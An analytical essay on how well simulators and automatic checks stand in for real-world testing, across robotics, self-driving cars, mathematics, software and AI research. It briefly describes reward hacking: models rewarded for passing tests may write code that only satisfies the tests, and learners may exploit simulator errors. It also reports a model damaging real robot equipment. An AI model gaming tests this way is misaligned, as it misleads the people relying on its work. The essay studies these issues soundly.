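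The simulation lemma does not capture this difference. Lobel and Parr show that a learner that finds the best policy in the simulator can fall short of the best real policy by up to twice their bound. If the bound is 50 points and the maximum score is 100, the guarantee is almost useless, because the simulator could underrate the best policy by 50 points and overrate the learner's choice by 50. The worst case is the same when choosing between two given policies, since the simulator could underrate one and overrate the other, but a search is much more likely to end up near it.

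Comparing policies in a simulator is safest when the policies were developed outside it and stay in situations its data cover. A developer can check both conditions, and can also measure how well simulated scores agree with real ones for policies that have already had real trials. But that agreement is weak evidence about policies found by a later search in the same simulator, because the search may lead to situations that none of the earlier policies entered.

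An engineer who adjusts a policy 1,000 times, testing each change in the simulator and keeping the better version, is also carrying out a search by hand. Davidson's plan to keep whichever learning algorithm scores best on digital tasks becomes a search too if AI systems generate thousands of candidates.

One remedy is to test the winner again in a setting not used in the search. In the example above, a second simulator with independent errors would give the lucky winner a score of about 60 on average and expose it. But simulators often share errors. Two networks trained on the same recording of a robot that never falls would probably both predict that a bad policy keeps walking, even if their internal designs differed. A real trial does not share that error, and a developer needs to run it only on the few policies that survive the search. Ten attempts to lift a real box were enough to show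 that the humanoid's final policy usually worked.

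## Robots and vehicles trained or tested in simulation

In robotics, researchers can test a simulation directly by running the same policy in the simulator and on a real machine and comparing the scores.

### How well simulation ranks robot policies

In *PolaRiS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built simulated copies of six real settings. A user films a scene for a few minutes, and software turns the video into a three-dimensional model for a physics simulator. A new scene takes less than 20 minutes of human work. The team tested four policies, all vision-language-action models, which are networks trained first on images and text and then on recordings of robots. In each setting, every policy made 20 real attempts and 50 simulated ones.

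Jain and colleagues measured agreement with the Pearson correlation. If R_i is the real score of policy i, S_i is its simulated score, and R̄ and S̄ are the averages, then

r = Σ(R_i − R̄)(S_i − S̄) / √[Σ(R_i − R̄)² · Σ(S_i − S̄)²].

The correlation is 1 when the pairs of scores lie exactly on a rising line, and near 0 when neither score helps to predict the other. It is still 1 if the simulator scores every policy ten points lower than the real-world trials do.

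They also measured rank violation, which shows how much real performance differs between policies that the simulator ranks in the wrong order. For each policy, they found the largest real difference between it and any policy the simulator misordered relative to it, then averaged these differences. Suppose three policies really succeed 80%, 60% and 50% of the time, and their simulated scores are 70%, 40% and 45%. The simulator has swapped the last two, whose real success rates differ by ten points, so the average violation is (0 + 10 + 10)/3, or about 6.7 points. The correlation is still 0.88, so a high correlation does not guarantee the right order.

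Scores in PolaRiS had an average correlation of 0.9 with performance on the real robot across the six settings, and 0.81 in the worst. LIBERO, an older simulated benchmark, did much worse. Nearly all the policies scored between 90% and 95% on it, although some performed well on the real robot and others poorly.

These results required a small change to the policies. When Jain and colleagues tested the original versions, the correlation was too low for a reliable ranking, mainly because the simulated images differed subtly from real ones. They then trained each policy briefly on about 350 simulated demonstrations from other scenes, though too much of this training made the agreement worse again. The simulation therefore tests a slightly altered copy of each policy, and a developer has to assume the alteration affects all candidates about equally.

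*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested eight robot policies in a learned simulator that generates video. The simulated trials started from the opening camera images of real trials on RoboArena, a large benchmark of real robots. An AI model then scored each of the 4,186 videos from 0 to 5 for progress on the task. The scores had a correlation of 0.989 with the real leaderboard, and the evaluation took about 100 hours on one high-end graphics chip. Partial credit helped because objects sometimes vanish from generated video, which would make a competent policy fail a pass/fail test.

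The team also edited the opening images to put the robot in places such as a mine tunnel and a spacecraft. The simulated scores still had a correlation of 0.970 with the leaderboard. But the leaderboard records trials in ordinary places, and nobody ran the policies in a real mine, so this shows only that the new scenery hardly changed the simulator's ranking.

DREAM, an evaluation system from August 2026, ranked policies correctly, but in most comparisons the simulated success rate was 7 to 14 percentage points below the real one. A developer could use it to choose between two policies, but would need real trials to find out whether the chosen policy succeeds 90% of the time, if only to measure the offset.

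All these studies compare few policies. Four policies can be ranked in 24 ways, so a simulator with no predictive value would still rank them correctly one time in 24. If we treat the policies as a random sample, the usual 95% interval for a correlation of 0.9 among four of them runs from about −0.45 to 0.998. For 0.989 among eight, it runs from 0.94 to 0.998. PolaRiS repeated its test in six settings, which makes luck a less likely explanation, but it used the same four policies each time. Policies of very different quality are also easy to rank. Developers more often have to choose between two versions of one policy that differ by a few points, and these correlations are little evidence that a simulator can identify the better one.

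Some learned simulators have been checked only against another simulator. In *PrimeSim*, Davies, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a simulator on 30,110 hours of robot demonstrations and reported a correlation of 0.99 between success rates in it and in LIBERO. This is good evidence that PrimeSim can reproduce LIBERO, but weak evidence about real robots, because LIBERO barely separated good policies from poor ones in the PolaRiS tests.

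### Training in simulation, and the difficulty of contact

Training is riskier than ranking because a learner can adapt to the simulator's mistakes, as the walking policies in Singh's audit did. Varying properties such as friction and lighting from one episode to the next, which engineers call domain randomisation, makes this harder. The developer looks for the policy π with the highest value of

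E_ξ[J_ξ(π)],

where ξ is one random choice of those properties, J_ξ(π) is the total score the policy can expect under it, and E_ξ is the average over all choices. A policy that works only at one exact value of friction will fail in most episodes. If the real values fall within the range that the developer tried, reality is just one more variation.

OpenAI's *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018) described an early demonstration in which a robotic hand turned a block to a series of requested positions. A policy trained in simulation with randomisation reached a median of 13 positions in a row on the real hand, compared with zero for one trained without it. Randomisation increased the training needed from about three years of simulated experience to about 100 years, which OpenAI's computers produced in roughly 50 hours.

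*VIRAL* (He et al., 2025) trained a humanoid robot entirely in simulation to walk to a table, put down one object and pick up another, guided by its own camera. The researchers randomised the simulated lighting, materials, camera settings and sensor delays, and adjusted the simulated hands and cameras to match the real ones. The real robot repeated the cycle up to 54 times without any real-world training. Training became reliable only with dozens of graphics chips. Computing power thus replaced most of the physical practice, but the researchers still had to measure the hands and cameras on the real robot.

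Randomisation covers only the properties that engineers thought to vary, and it cannot correct equations that are wrong at every setting. Contact is the main example. When a plug touches the rim of a socket, a fraction of a millimetre can determine whether it slides in or jams, and the force can change sharply within milliseconds. Jain and colleagues list soft objects and complex contact among the things current physics simulators handle poorly, and they used rigid objects in all six of their settings. Learned simulators have a similar weakness. According to Jeon and colleagues, generated objects often do not stay consistent when a robot keeps touching them, and fixing this would probably take much more data on physical interaction. Davies and colleagues left robots with many-jointed hands out of their training data to keep the format simple.

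### GPT-6 Astra as a robot controller

Soon after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, robotics researchers tried using it to control robots directly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, tested it on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. At each turn, Astra received images from three cameras and the current position of the arms, and returned a target position for a gripper. Ordinary software then calculated the joint movements. The researchers did no robot-specific training and used no learned robot policy.

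Across 2,100 trials, Astra succeeded 22.5% of the time. DM0.5, the best of 40 public policies trained on robot data, succeeded 19.3% of the time. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 succeeded 0.9% of the time with the same software, so the software alone cannot explain Astra's result.

Astra's strengths were very different from those of the robot-trained policies. In tasks with open-ended instructions, it succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 2% for DM0.5. It arranged blocks to form the largest possible number in 60% of attempts, while no public policy exceeded 5%. But in tasks that demanded precision, Astra succeeded in 4% of attempts, compared with about 20% for the best public policies. It never inserted a set of tubes, which DM0.5 did 59% of the time. It completed a tower of blocks in 2% of attempts, compared with 79% for the best policy, and in one attempt knocked over the tower while reaching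 for the next block.

The comparison was not quite even. Astra received a written description of each task and of how the benchmark awards partial credit, and the public policies did not. However, Astra's interface may have held it back, since it provided no depth measurements and did not let Astra adjust a movement halfway through. The researchers could not rule out that Astra had seen material about the benchmark during training.

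A larger uncertainty is where the skill came from. OpenAI has not disclosed what Astra was trained on, and Dong and colleagues point out that tests of this kind do not show whether its training included robot data or a dedicated stage of robot training. If Astra learned mostly from text, images and software, its robot results support Davidson's hope that learning on digital tasks will carry over to physical ones. If it learned from a large collection of robot recordings, the results mainly show that such recordings are useful.

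Other recent models have similar strengths and weaknesses. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared Astra with GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon on another simulated benchmark. On a scale from 0 to 1, the four models scored between 0.86 and 0.99 for following instructions, but only 0.39 to 0.47 for general handling of objects, where the leading robot-trained policies scored 0.63 to 0.66. All four models scored zero at stacking bowls, mostly because they kept failing to grip the rim.

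In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested Astra in simulation and on a real two-armed robot. The table shows their main results alongside the RoboDojo result.

| Test | Setting | Demonstrations given to Astra | Astra's success | Best robot-trained policy in the comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo | Simulated, 42 tasks | None | 22.5% | 19.3% | Zhang and colleagues |
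| RoboTwin 2.0 | Simulated, 50 two-armed tasks | Yes | 76.0% | 66.8% | Zhou and colleagues |
| RoboCasa GR1 | Simulated, 24 tasks with many-jointed hands | Yes | 19.0% | 60.5% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Laboratory robot | Real, 5 tasks | None | 40% | Not tested | Zhou and colleagues |
| Laboratory robot | Real, the same 5 tasks | One | 80% | Not tested | Zhou and colleagues |

The 36-point difference between Astra's 76% on RoboTwin and its 40% on the real robot doesn't measure the sim-to-real gap. Astra had demonstrations to consult in the simulated test but none in the real trials that produced the 40%, and the robots and tasks also differed. The researchers made some of the real tasks deliberately awkward, such as picking up a mango too long for the gripper while a peach blocked the way. With one demonstration, Astra succeeded in 80% of the real trials, which doesn't show that reality is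 easier than simulation either. The real results also come from only 25 trials per condition, so the 95% interval around 40% runs from about 23% to 59%. Measuring the gap would require the same tasks on the same robot in both settings, as in PolaRiS.

The two teams also got different results from demonstrations. When Zhang and colleagues showed Astra one example from a different layout of the same task, its success fell from 22.9% to 17.9% if the example was given as images and arm positions, and to 12.9% if it was a written account. On five tasks from a version of LIBERO, Zhou and colleagues found that combining images, movements and written steps raised success from 64% to 86%, while showing only the first and last images lowered it to 46%. The form of the demonstration clearly matters, but the tasks also differed, so nobody can yet say which difference explains the conflicting results.

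On five simulated tasks that depend on contact, Astra succeeded 14% of the time with cameras alone and 50% of the time when the software also gave it the measured forces as text. Missing force information therefore explains only part of its trouble with contact.

Simulation also gives Astra time that a real task might not. In *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?*, Jedlicki, Sethi and Yang (2026) tested Astra on 800 episodes that require memory, such as finding a cube after someone has covered and moved it. Astra succeeded in 92.1%. People had scored 90.5%, but they chose from a menu of ready-made skills instead of steering the arm. Each of Astra's decisions took about 18 seconds, and the simulator paused until it answered. Even with those pauses, Astra succeeded 54% of the time at pressing a button just as a moving cube reached a target, one of its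 two weakest tasks. On RoboDojo, Zhou and colleagues found that Astra averaged 28 minutes per attempt, more than ten times as long as one family of robot-trained policies.

A simulated score also does not reflect how dangerous a mistake would be. If a simulated arm slams into the table, the benchmark records one failed attempt. When Zhang and colleagues moved to real hardware, Astra repeatedly gave unsafe commands, some of which damaged equipment, and the team stopped the official test. Of the 33 real trials they kept, one (3%) succeeded completely. Those trials are a selected sample, so the 3% is not an estimate of Astra's ability, but the damage did occur, and the 2,100 simulated trials had not measured it.

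Better software around the model may help. Wu, Liao and colleagues (2026) reported in *Embo-Harness* that 15 of 20 real trials succeeded without demonstrations. In their simulated experiments, sharper camera images alone raised Astra's success rate from 65% to 83%. Their full design also lets Astra correct movements proposed by a robot-trained policy, so the team's best results may not be due to Astra alone.

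### Why driving took decades

Google began the self-driving project that became Waymo in 2009, and Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the general public in 2020. By then its software had driven about 20 million miles on public roads and about 15 billion in simulation, so it had plenty of simulated practice. AlphaZero needed only hours to learn chess because its program contained the whole game, whereas a driving simulator contains only the situations its engineers know about, with road users who behave as the engineers expect. Engineers discovered many other situations, such as unusual roadworks or a police officer waving traffic through a red light, by encountering them on the road. Because a mistake could kill someone, this testing had to proceed slowly, with a person ready to take the wheel.

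Companies now use simulation mainly to learn more from real driving. Engineers can replay a recorded drive with new software, or change the recording so that a cyclist swerves a second earlier. In February 2026 Waymo introduced a learned simulator, the Waymo World Model, that generates camera images and laser measurements of situations its cars have rarely or never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. The underlying model learned what these look like from ordinary video. Waymo's engineers can test whether the car reacts sensibly, although they may have no real laser recording of a tornado to check the simulation against.

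Proving that a car is safe is a separate problem from making it safe. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. If cars cause f deaths per mile on average, the probability of seeing none in n miles is about

e^(−fn).

Human drivers in the United States were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. For a driverless car with that same rate, the probability of a deathless run falls to 5% when fn reaches about 3, which gives

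n = 3.0 / (1.09 × 10^(−8)) ≈ 275 million miles.

Driving about 275 million miles without a death would establish, at 95% confidence, that a fleet's fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

The 275 million miles are a minimum. If one death occurs, by the same reasoning, a company would need about 435 million miles. To estimate the fatality rate to within 20%, it would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. After a major software change, the earlier miles may no longer count.

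Commercial fleets can now reach the minimum of 275 million miles. Waymo had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver by February 2026, and a fleet of 3,000 cars that each cover 150 miles a day would reach 275 million in about 20 months. But such a fleet already carries the public, so the company must decide that the cars are safe enough to use before it has the proof. Companies can get earlier evidence from injuries and minor collisions, which happen far more often than deaths, if they assume that a car that causes fewer of these will also cause fewer deaths.

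Simulation can help with rare events by splitting the problem in two. Suppose f(s) is how often a dangerous situation s arises per mile, and p(s) is the probability that the car crashes when it does. The overall crash rate is

Σ_s f(s) · p(s).

If a child runs out from behind a parked van once in every million miles, a real fleet would encounter this about 275 times in 275 million miles. A simulator can run the situation 100,000 times in a day, varying the speed, distance and weather. If the car hits the child in 20 of those runs, the probability of a collision in that situation, p(s), is 0.0002, and the situation adds 0.2 collisions per billion miles.

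Only f(s) in this calculation comes from road data. The estimate of p(s) assumes that the simulated child moves as real children do, and that the simulated brakes and sensors behave like the car's own. If simulated children always stop when they see the car, another million runs will make the estimate more precise without correcting the error. The sum also leaves out every situation that nobody has listed. Engineers can partly check the simulator by using it to predict common events, such as hard braking, and comparing the predictions with the fleet's records, but a simulator that predicts hard braking correctly could still be wrong about fatal crashes.

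Records of real crashes can supply some of the missing situations. Scanlon and colleagues (2021), a team at Waymo, reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from one part of Arizona and substituted Waymo's software for one driver at a time. The software avoided all 52 crashes in which it replaced the driver who had started the crash. It avoided 82% of the 39 in which it replaced the other driver, and most of the rest became less severe. The team had to assume that other road users would have acted as they did in the real crash. The reconstructions also could not include new kinds of crash that driverless cars might cause, because the records covered only crashes caused by human drivers.

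### Robots that improve how they learn

A robot that practises improves its policy. For a self-accelerating loop, it would also have to improve its training process, then use the better process to make the next improvement. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, an October 2026 review by Luo, Bai and colleagues, examines how close robotics has come to such a loop.

Luo and colleagues compare the conditions for self-improvement in digital and physical systems. A coding agent can test a new version of its program automatically, run many versions at once and restore an old copy if the new one is worse. A robot's success has to be measured with sensors, human observers or a learned detector, any of which can be wrong. If a detector classifies a loose grip as firm, training will reinforce the loose grip. Each attempt also wears the robot's parts, and restoring old software does not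 repair them. Conditions also change as the robot works, so a method that succeeded earlier may fail once the gripper's fingers have worn smooth.

These differences affect which improvements last. In the review's main example, a robot arm keeps missing the same grasp. More practice might only repeat the grasps it already makes well. A better model of contact would not help if the controller could not act on it. A successful fix might stop working when someone replaces the gripper.

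The review finds evidence that physical experience can improve a robot's behaviour, make later learning easier and improve the training procedure. In one system, ENPIRE, coding agents use the results of robot experiments to rewrite the software that trains the robot. But no physical study in the review has yet isolated a gain from recursion, in which an improved improver makes a better improvement to itself. The review proposes a two-round experiment to test for such a gain.

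In their November survey, Dong and colleagues are more hopeful about this route. They expect a general agent to practise first in virtual worlds built from real data, then move into the real world, where its experience would help make the virtual worlds more accurate. They see the results with GPT-6 Astra as a sign that this could work. They also find that few existing systems change their own improvement process. For such a change to count as recursion, they require the changed process to produce a better next improvement than the original would have. Researchers can test this on a coding agent by starting both processes from the same saved copy. With a robot, they would need two closely matched machines, or a way to separate the effect of the new process from months of wear on the old hardware.

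## Mathematics, software and AI research, where the work itself happens on a computer

Proving a theorem is a digital task, so a proof needs no further test in the physical world, whereas a robot policy that succeeds in simulation can still fail on a real table. For other digital tasks, a computer can check only part of what people want from the result. A program can determine with certainty who won a game of chess, but not whether a piece of software is worth using.

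### Games with exact rules

AlphaZero is the standard example of an AI that surpassed people using only feedback from a computer. Silver, Hubert and colleagues at DeepMind described its training in 2018. A neural network looks at a chess position and produces a probability P(a) for each legal move a, along with an estimate v of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Before choosing a move, the program explores about 800 continuations. At each position along the way, it follows the move with the highest value of

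Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a)),

where Q(a) is the average estimate for the positions that move has led to so far, N(a) is how often the search has tried it, N is the total for all moves, and c controls how much the search explores. The second part of the formula shrinks each time the search tries a move. A move that looked promising at first therefore gets more attention only if it keeps leading to good positions.

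When the game ends, the rules give its actual result z, which is 1, 0 or −1. Training then changes the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ_a π(a) log P(a),

where π(a) is the share of the search spent on move a. The first term improves the network's estimates of who is winning. The second trains it to pick out at a glance the moves it previously needed a search to find. The better network then guides better searches, and the loop repeats. After nine hours of training, AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, then a champion chess program. It won 155, lost six and drew the rest.

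Because AlphaZero practised real chess, any trick that won games in training would also win them against Stockfish.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Proof checkers provide a similar automatic check in mathematics. A person or an AI writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program verifies that each step follows from the axioms or from earlier results. In 2024 DeepMind adapted AlphaZero's method to formal proofs. Its system, AlphaProof, practised on tens of millions of formal problems, using Lean to test its attempts. It then solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad.

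Two years later, AI was solving problems that no mathematician had been able to solve. In September 2026 OpenAI used an unreleased model to settle the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. It took 10,000 agents 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026). If every agent ran throughout, their combined running time was about 100 years. Cole (2026) reports in *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof* that the formal verification took another 17 hours.

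The proof shows that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up" (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026). In a blow-up, the speed of the fluid in the equations becomes infinite. Real water consists of molecules and cannot do this, so the equations must stop describing it before that point. The agents proved the theorem without physical experiments, but the theorem does not show what real water does instead. Finding that out would take a physical experiment, or a better model validated by one.

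A proof checker also does not check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, so the statement "a − b is never negative" is true of natural numbers there, although in ordinary arithmetic 2 − 3 is −1. Somebody has to read the statement and its definitions to catch such mismatches. This is a form of validation, but it takes far less work than checking the proof, and nobody has to repeat it for each new attempt.

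Proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose are less reliable than machine-checked ones. OpenAI released a collection of AI-generated results on October 6, with formal versions of many of the proofs. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). A proof checker will reject any step that depends on a wrong sign, which a human reader can miss.

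Scores on mathematics tests have risen just as quickly. Tier 4, the hardest part of the FrontierMath benchmark, consists of research-level problems with answers that a computer can check. The best AI score was about 5% when Tier 4 appeared in July 2025. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on a revised version. The revision makes the two scores slightly less comparable, but it cannot explain such a large rise.

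These results show that AI does not always need physical trials to surpass people. They are weaker evidence that AI can direct its own research, because people chose the Navier–Stokes problem and had already stated precisely what would count as a solution.

In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to the use of famous problems as AI benchmarks. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Nineteenth-century attempts to prove Fermat's Last Theorem offer some support for this view. They failed, but they helped to create algebraic number theory, which mathematicians went on to use for much else. A correct proof that nobody can follow might settle a question without any such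 benefit.

This is Goodhart's law applied to a whole field. Solved problems were a reasonable measure of mathematical progress when people had to develop new ideas to solve them, but they may be a worse one now that companies aim at them directly. No computer can yet check whether a proof has deepened anyone's understanding, though the objection does not cast doubt on AI's ability to prove theorems.

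### Software that passes its tests

Programmers usually check software by running tests, which give the program certain inputs and compare its outputs with the right answers. A test of a sorting program might confirm that it turns 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3, but a program that always printed 1, 2, 3 would also pass. Tests run in seconds, which makes them convenient for reinforcement learning, but a model rewarded for passing them may learn to write code that does only what the tests check.

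SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark, contains 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. A model proposes a change to the code, and an automated grader accepts it if it passes a set of tests. In a real project, the maintainers, who are responsible for the code, decide whether to merge a change. To compare the two standards, METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 changes by five AI models. It also included 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and did not tell the maintainers which were which.

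The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, so their judgement was inconsistent or had shifted since the original changes were merged. METR allowed for this by dividing the AI models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a rate of 34%, for example, became 50%. The adjusted rates were still on average 24 percentage points below the models' automated scores, compared with 35 points before the adjustment.

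The 68% figure comes from only 47 changes, so the true rate could be as low as about 55% from sampling error alone. The adjusted gap would then be about 16 points, which is still substantial.

Some of the rejected changes worked but were untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or did not fix the reported problem, despite passing every test. In an analysis of coding benchmarks, OpenAI notes that some tests also reject valid solutions, because programmers wrote them to check for one particular solution. METR looked for such tests in a small sample and found them in only one of 27 problems.

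METR's study tested older models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model had a single attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a change after a maintainer's comments, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults. The adjusted merge rate rose about ten points a year more slowly than the automated score. But when METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to about four points a year, with a standard error of 12. So the study is good evidence that test scores overstated how useful the code was, but it isn't good evidence that the models were improving more slowly than their scores suggested.

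Merged code may still not lead to software that anyone wants. According to a September 2026 article from MIT Sloan, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. With a 180% increase, each release involves about 2.2 times as much coding activity as before (2.8/1.3). Some of the extra work may have improved the releases, but there is little sign of this in the download figures.

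But an AI company can often collect the missing feedback on software quickly. A maintainer can review a small change within hours, and when the company writes code for its own researchers, they find out the same day whether it helps. People still have to judge the software, but this rarely takes months or years, as a medical trial does.

### Training runs as real experiments

An AI company can test a new training method by training a model with it and measuring the result. This happens entirely on computers, but the run is a real experiment, because the trained model is what the researchers want to learn about. The main limit is computing power. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips for research and each experiment uses 1,000 of them for a week. It can test only 100 ideas a week, even if its AI researchers think of 10,000.

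Companies stretch this budget by trying ideas on small models first. A small run used to predict a large one is a stand-in for it, and can mislead researchers much as a simulator can. The company can check the prediction only by paying for some large runs.

Within these limits, researchers can measure how much AI helps. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot experiment by METR, randomly assigned people to work with one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours to make the same training script run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Random assignment makes this better evidence of cause and effect than comparing a company's output before and after it adopts a new model. But a script's running time is unusually easy to measure, and the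 participants didn't have to decide which problem was worth solving.

### The length of task that AI can finish

To estimate the length of task that a model can finish, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, which we can write as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, and β determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is 20 hours and β is 1, the model completes five-hour tasks 80% of the time and 20-hour tasks 50% of the time, so a 20-hour horizon doesn't mean that it can reliably do 20 hours of work.

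In March 2025, leading models could finish tasks that take a person about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's estimates in November with longer tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task doubles about every 3.6 months, which would multiply it by ten in a year. But even a digital benchmark can take a lot of human time to calibrate, and the human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates because timing experts on week-long tasks is slow and expensive.

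Errors in those times affect the level of the horizon more than its growth. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thought, every model's horizon doubles but the doubling time stays the same. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. An error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A bias could still distort the trend if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, because those tasks would look shorter than they are. The analysis could not test for this without more data from METR.

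It is also unclear whether each doubling is an equal step in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Between about two and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The tasks came from an earlier suite, which METR (2026) had enlarged in January. Only 31 of the 228 took people eight hours or more, so there was much less evidence about long tasks than short ones.

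METR's November tests also included tasks without a checkable answer. Models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged whether they would use them. The staff considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks require the kind of judgement that research directors need, though METR has too few such tasks to establish a trend.

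### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI has measured its agents on the work its researchers give them. The share of two-to-four-hour tasks that the agents completed without human help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

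These figures come from real work, but OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Suppose agents complete 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If easy tasks go from a quarter of the total to three quarters, the overall success rate rises from 22.5% to 47.5% without any improvement in the agents. Researchers who trust their agents more may instead give them harder tasks, which would hide some of the progress. A fixed set of tasks avoids this problem but gradually becomes less like researchers' current work. METR's fixed tasks and OpenAI's changing ones have different weaknesses, so rapid improvement on both is stronger evidence than improvement on either alone.

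People still make most of the larger decisions. In September OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. Researchers interviewed for the November report complained about the agents' judgement, and when they discussed ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited people. But as The Rundown AI notes, they also said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped to produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to that model.

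### Whether practice in these fields improves other work

Most useful work is neither mathematics nor programming, so it matters a great deal whether skill in these fields carries over to other work. Reed doubts that it does, because AI companies pay for training environments that each fix a single failure. Reed quotes the researcher Zhengdong Wang, who recalls that larger models used to bring "bundles of capabilities", whereas developers now have to work for each capability. If reinforcement learning spread skills widely, Reed would expect the companies to have shown it by now.

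However, the market for environments is a poor test of whether skills transfer between tasks. A week of an engineer's time costs a company a few thousand dollars, which is worth paying to fix a common failure even if the model would eventually have learned the skill from other practice. Controlled experiments can measure transfer more directly by training a model on one task and testing it on another.

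Chu, Zhai and colleagues ran one such experiment in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025). A model practised a card game in which it had to combine four numbers to make 24, with jacks, queens and kings all worth 10. The researchers then changed the values of those cards to 11, 12 and 13. Reinforcement learning under the old rule raised the model's success rate under the new one from 11.5% to 15%. Training it instead to copy worked solutions lowered that rate to 3.4%. Reinforcement learning therefore taught the model something that carried over to the new rule, but the gain was small and the two games were nearly the same.

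Transfer between less similar fields seems to depend on what the model has already read. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), Cheng, Hao and colleagues compared six kinds of reasoning task. Practice in other fields readily improved the model's performance in mathematics, code and science, while logic puzzles, simulation problems and questions about tables mostly needed practice of their own. The researchers attribute this to the model having seen far more mathematics, code and science in its initial training on text. If they are right, reinforcement learning partly brings out abilities that came from text, which supports Reed's worry about occupations that have left few written records.

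Another experiment tested whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities at all. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that succeeds 2% of the time will almost certainly succeed at least once in 256 attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning by giving them many attempts at each problem. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but with enough attempts the original models solved as many problems or more. Training had made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve occasionally. Later that year, in *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a small model for much longer on a wider mix of tasks. It learned to solve some problems that the original model failed at every attempt, including a type of puzzle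 absent from its training.

All four experiments used models far weaker than today's, and every task was digital. They show that practice can transfer, but they give no reason to expect that practice on code will make a model good at negotiating.

Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, written before the 2026 results, explains why rising benchmark scores are weak evidence of transfer. AI companies treat popular benchmarks as goals and pay for training data that closely resembles them, so a high score may come from practice on nearly identical problems. The essay also reported no sign that reinforcement learning would make language models far better than people in a narrow field, as it had done for Go programs. The Navier–Stokes proof is strong evidence against that prediction in mathematics, but the point about benchmarks is still valid.

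Progress has been uneven, as this account would predict. Epoch AI, a research group, found that AI capabilities had accelerated on three measures, which mostly cover programming and mathematics. It found no acceleration on a fourth, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models attempt without external tools. Epoch AI notes that developers have not concentrated on that kind of task, but it also had too little earlier data to be confident that the trend was unchanged.

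Evidence of wider transfer has to come from tasks that developers did not target. GPT-6 Astra's control of robots may be an example, but OpenAI has not disclosed whether its training included robot data. METR's evaluation-design task may be a better example, because no program can grade the designs. A year ago METR rated every model's work on the task "clearly below the bar", and now rates Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Practice on code and mathematics may have contributed to that improvement, but so may better text data or training on human ratings, and one task is not enough to separate their effects.

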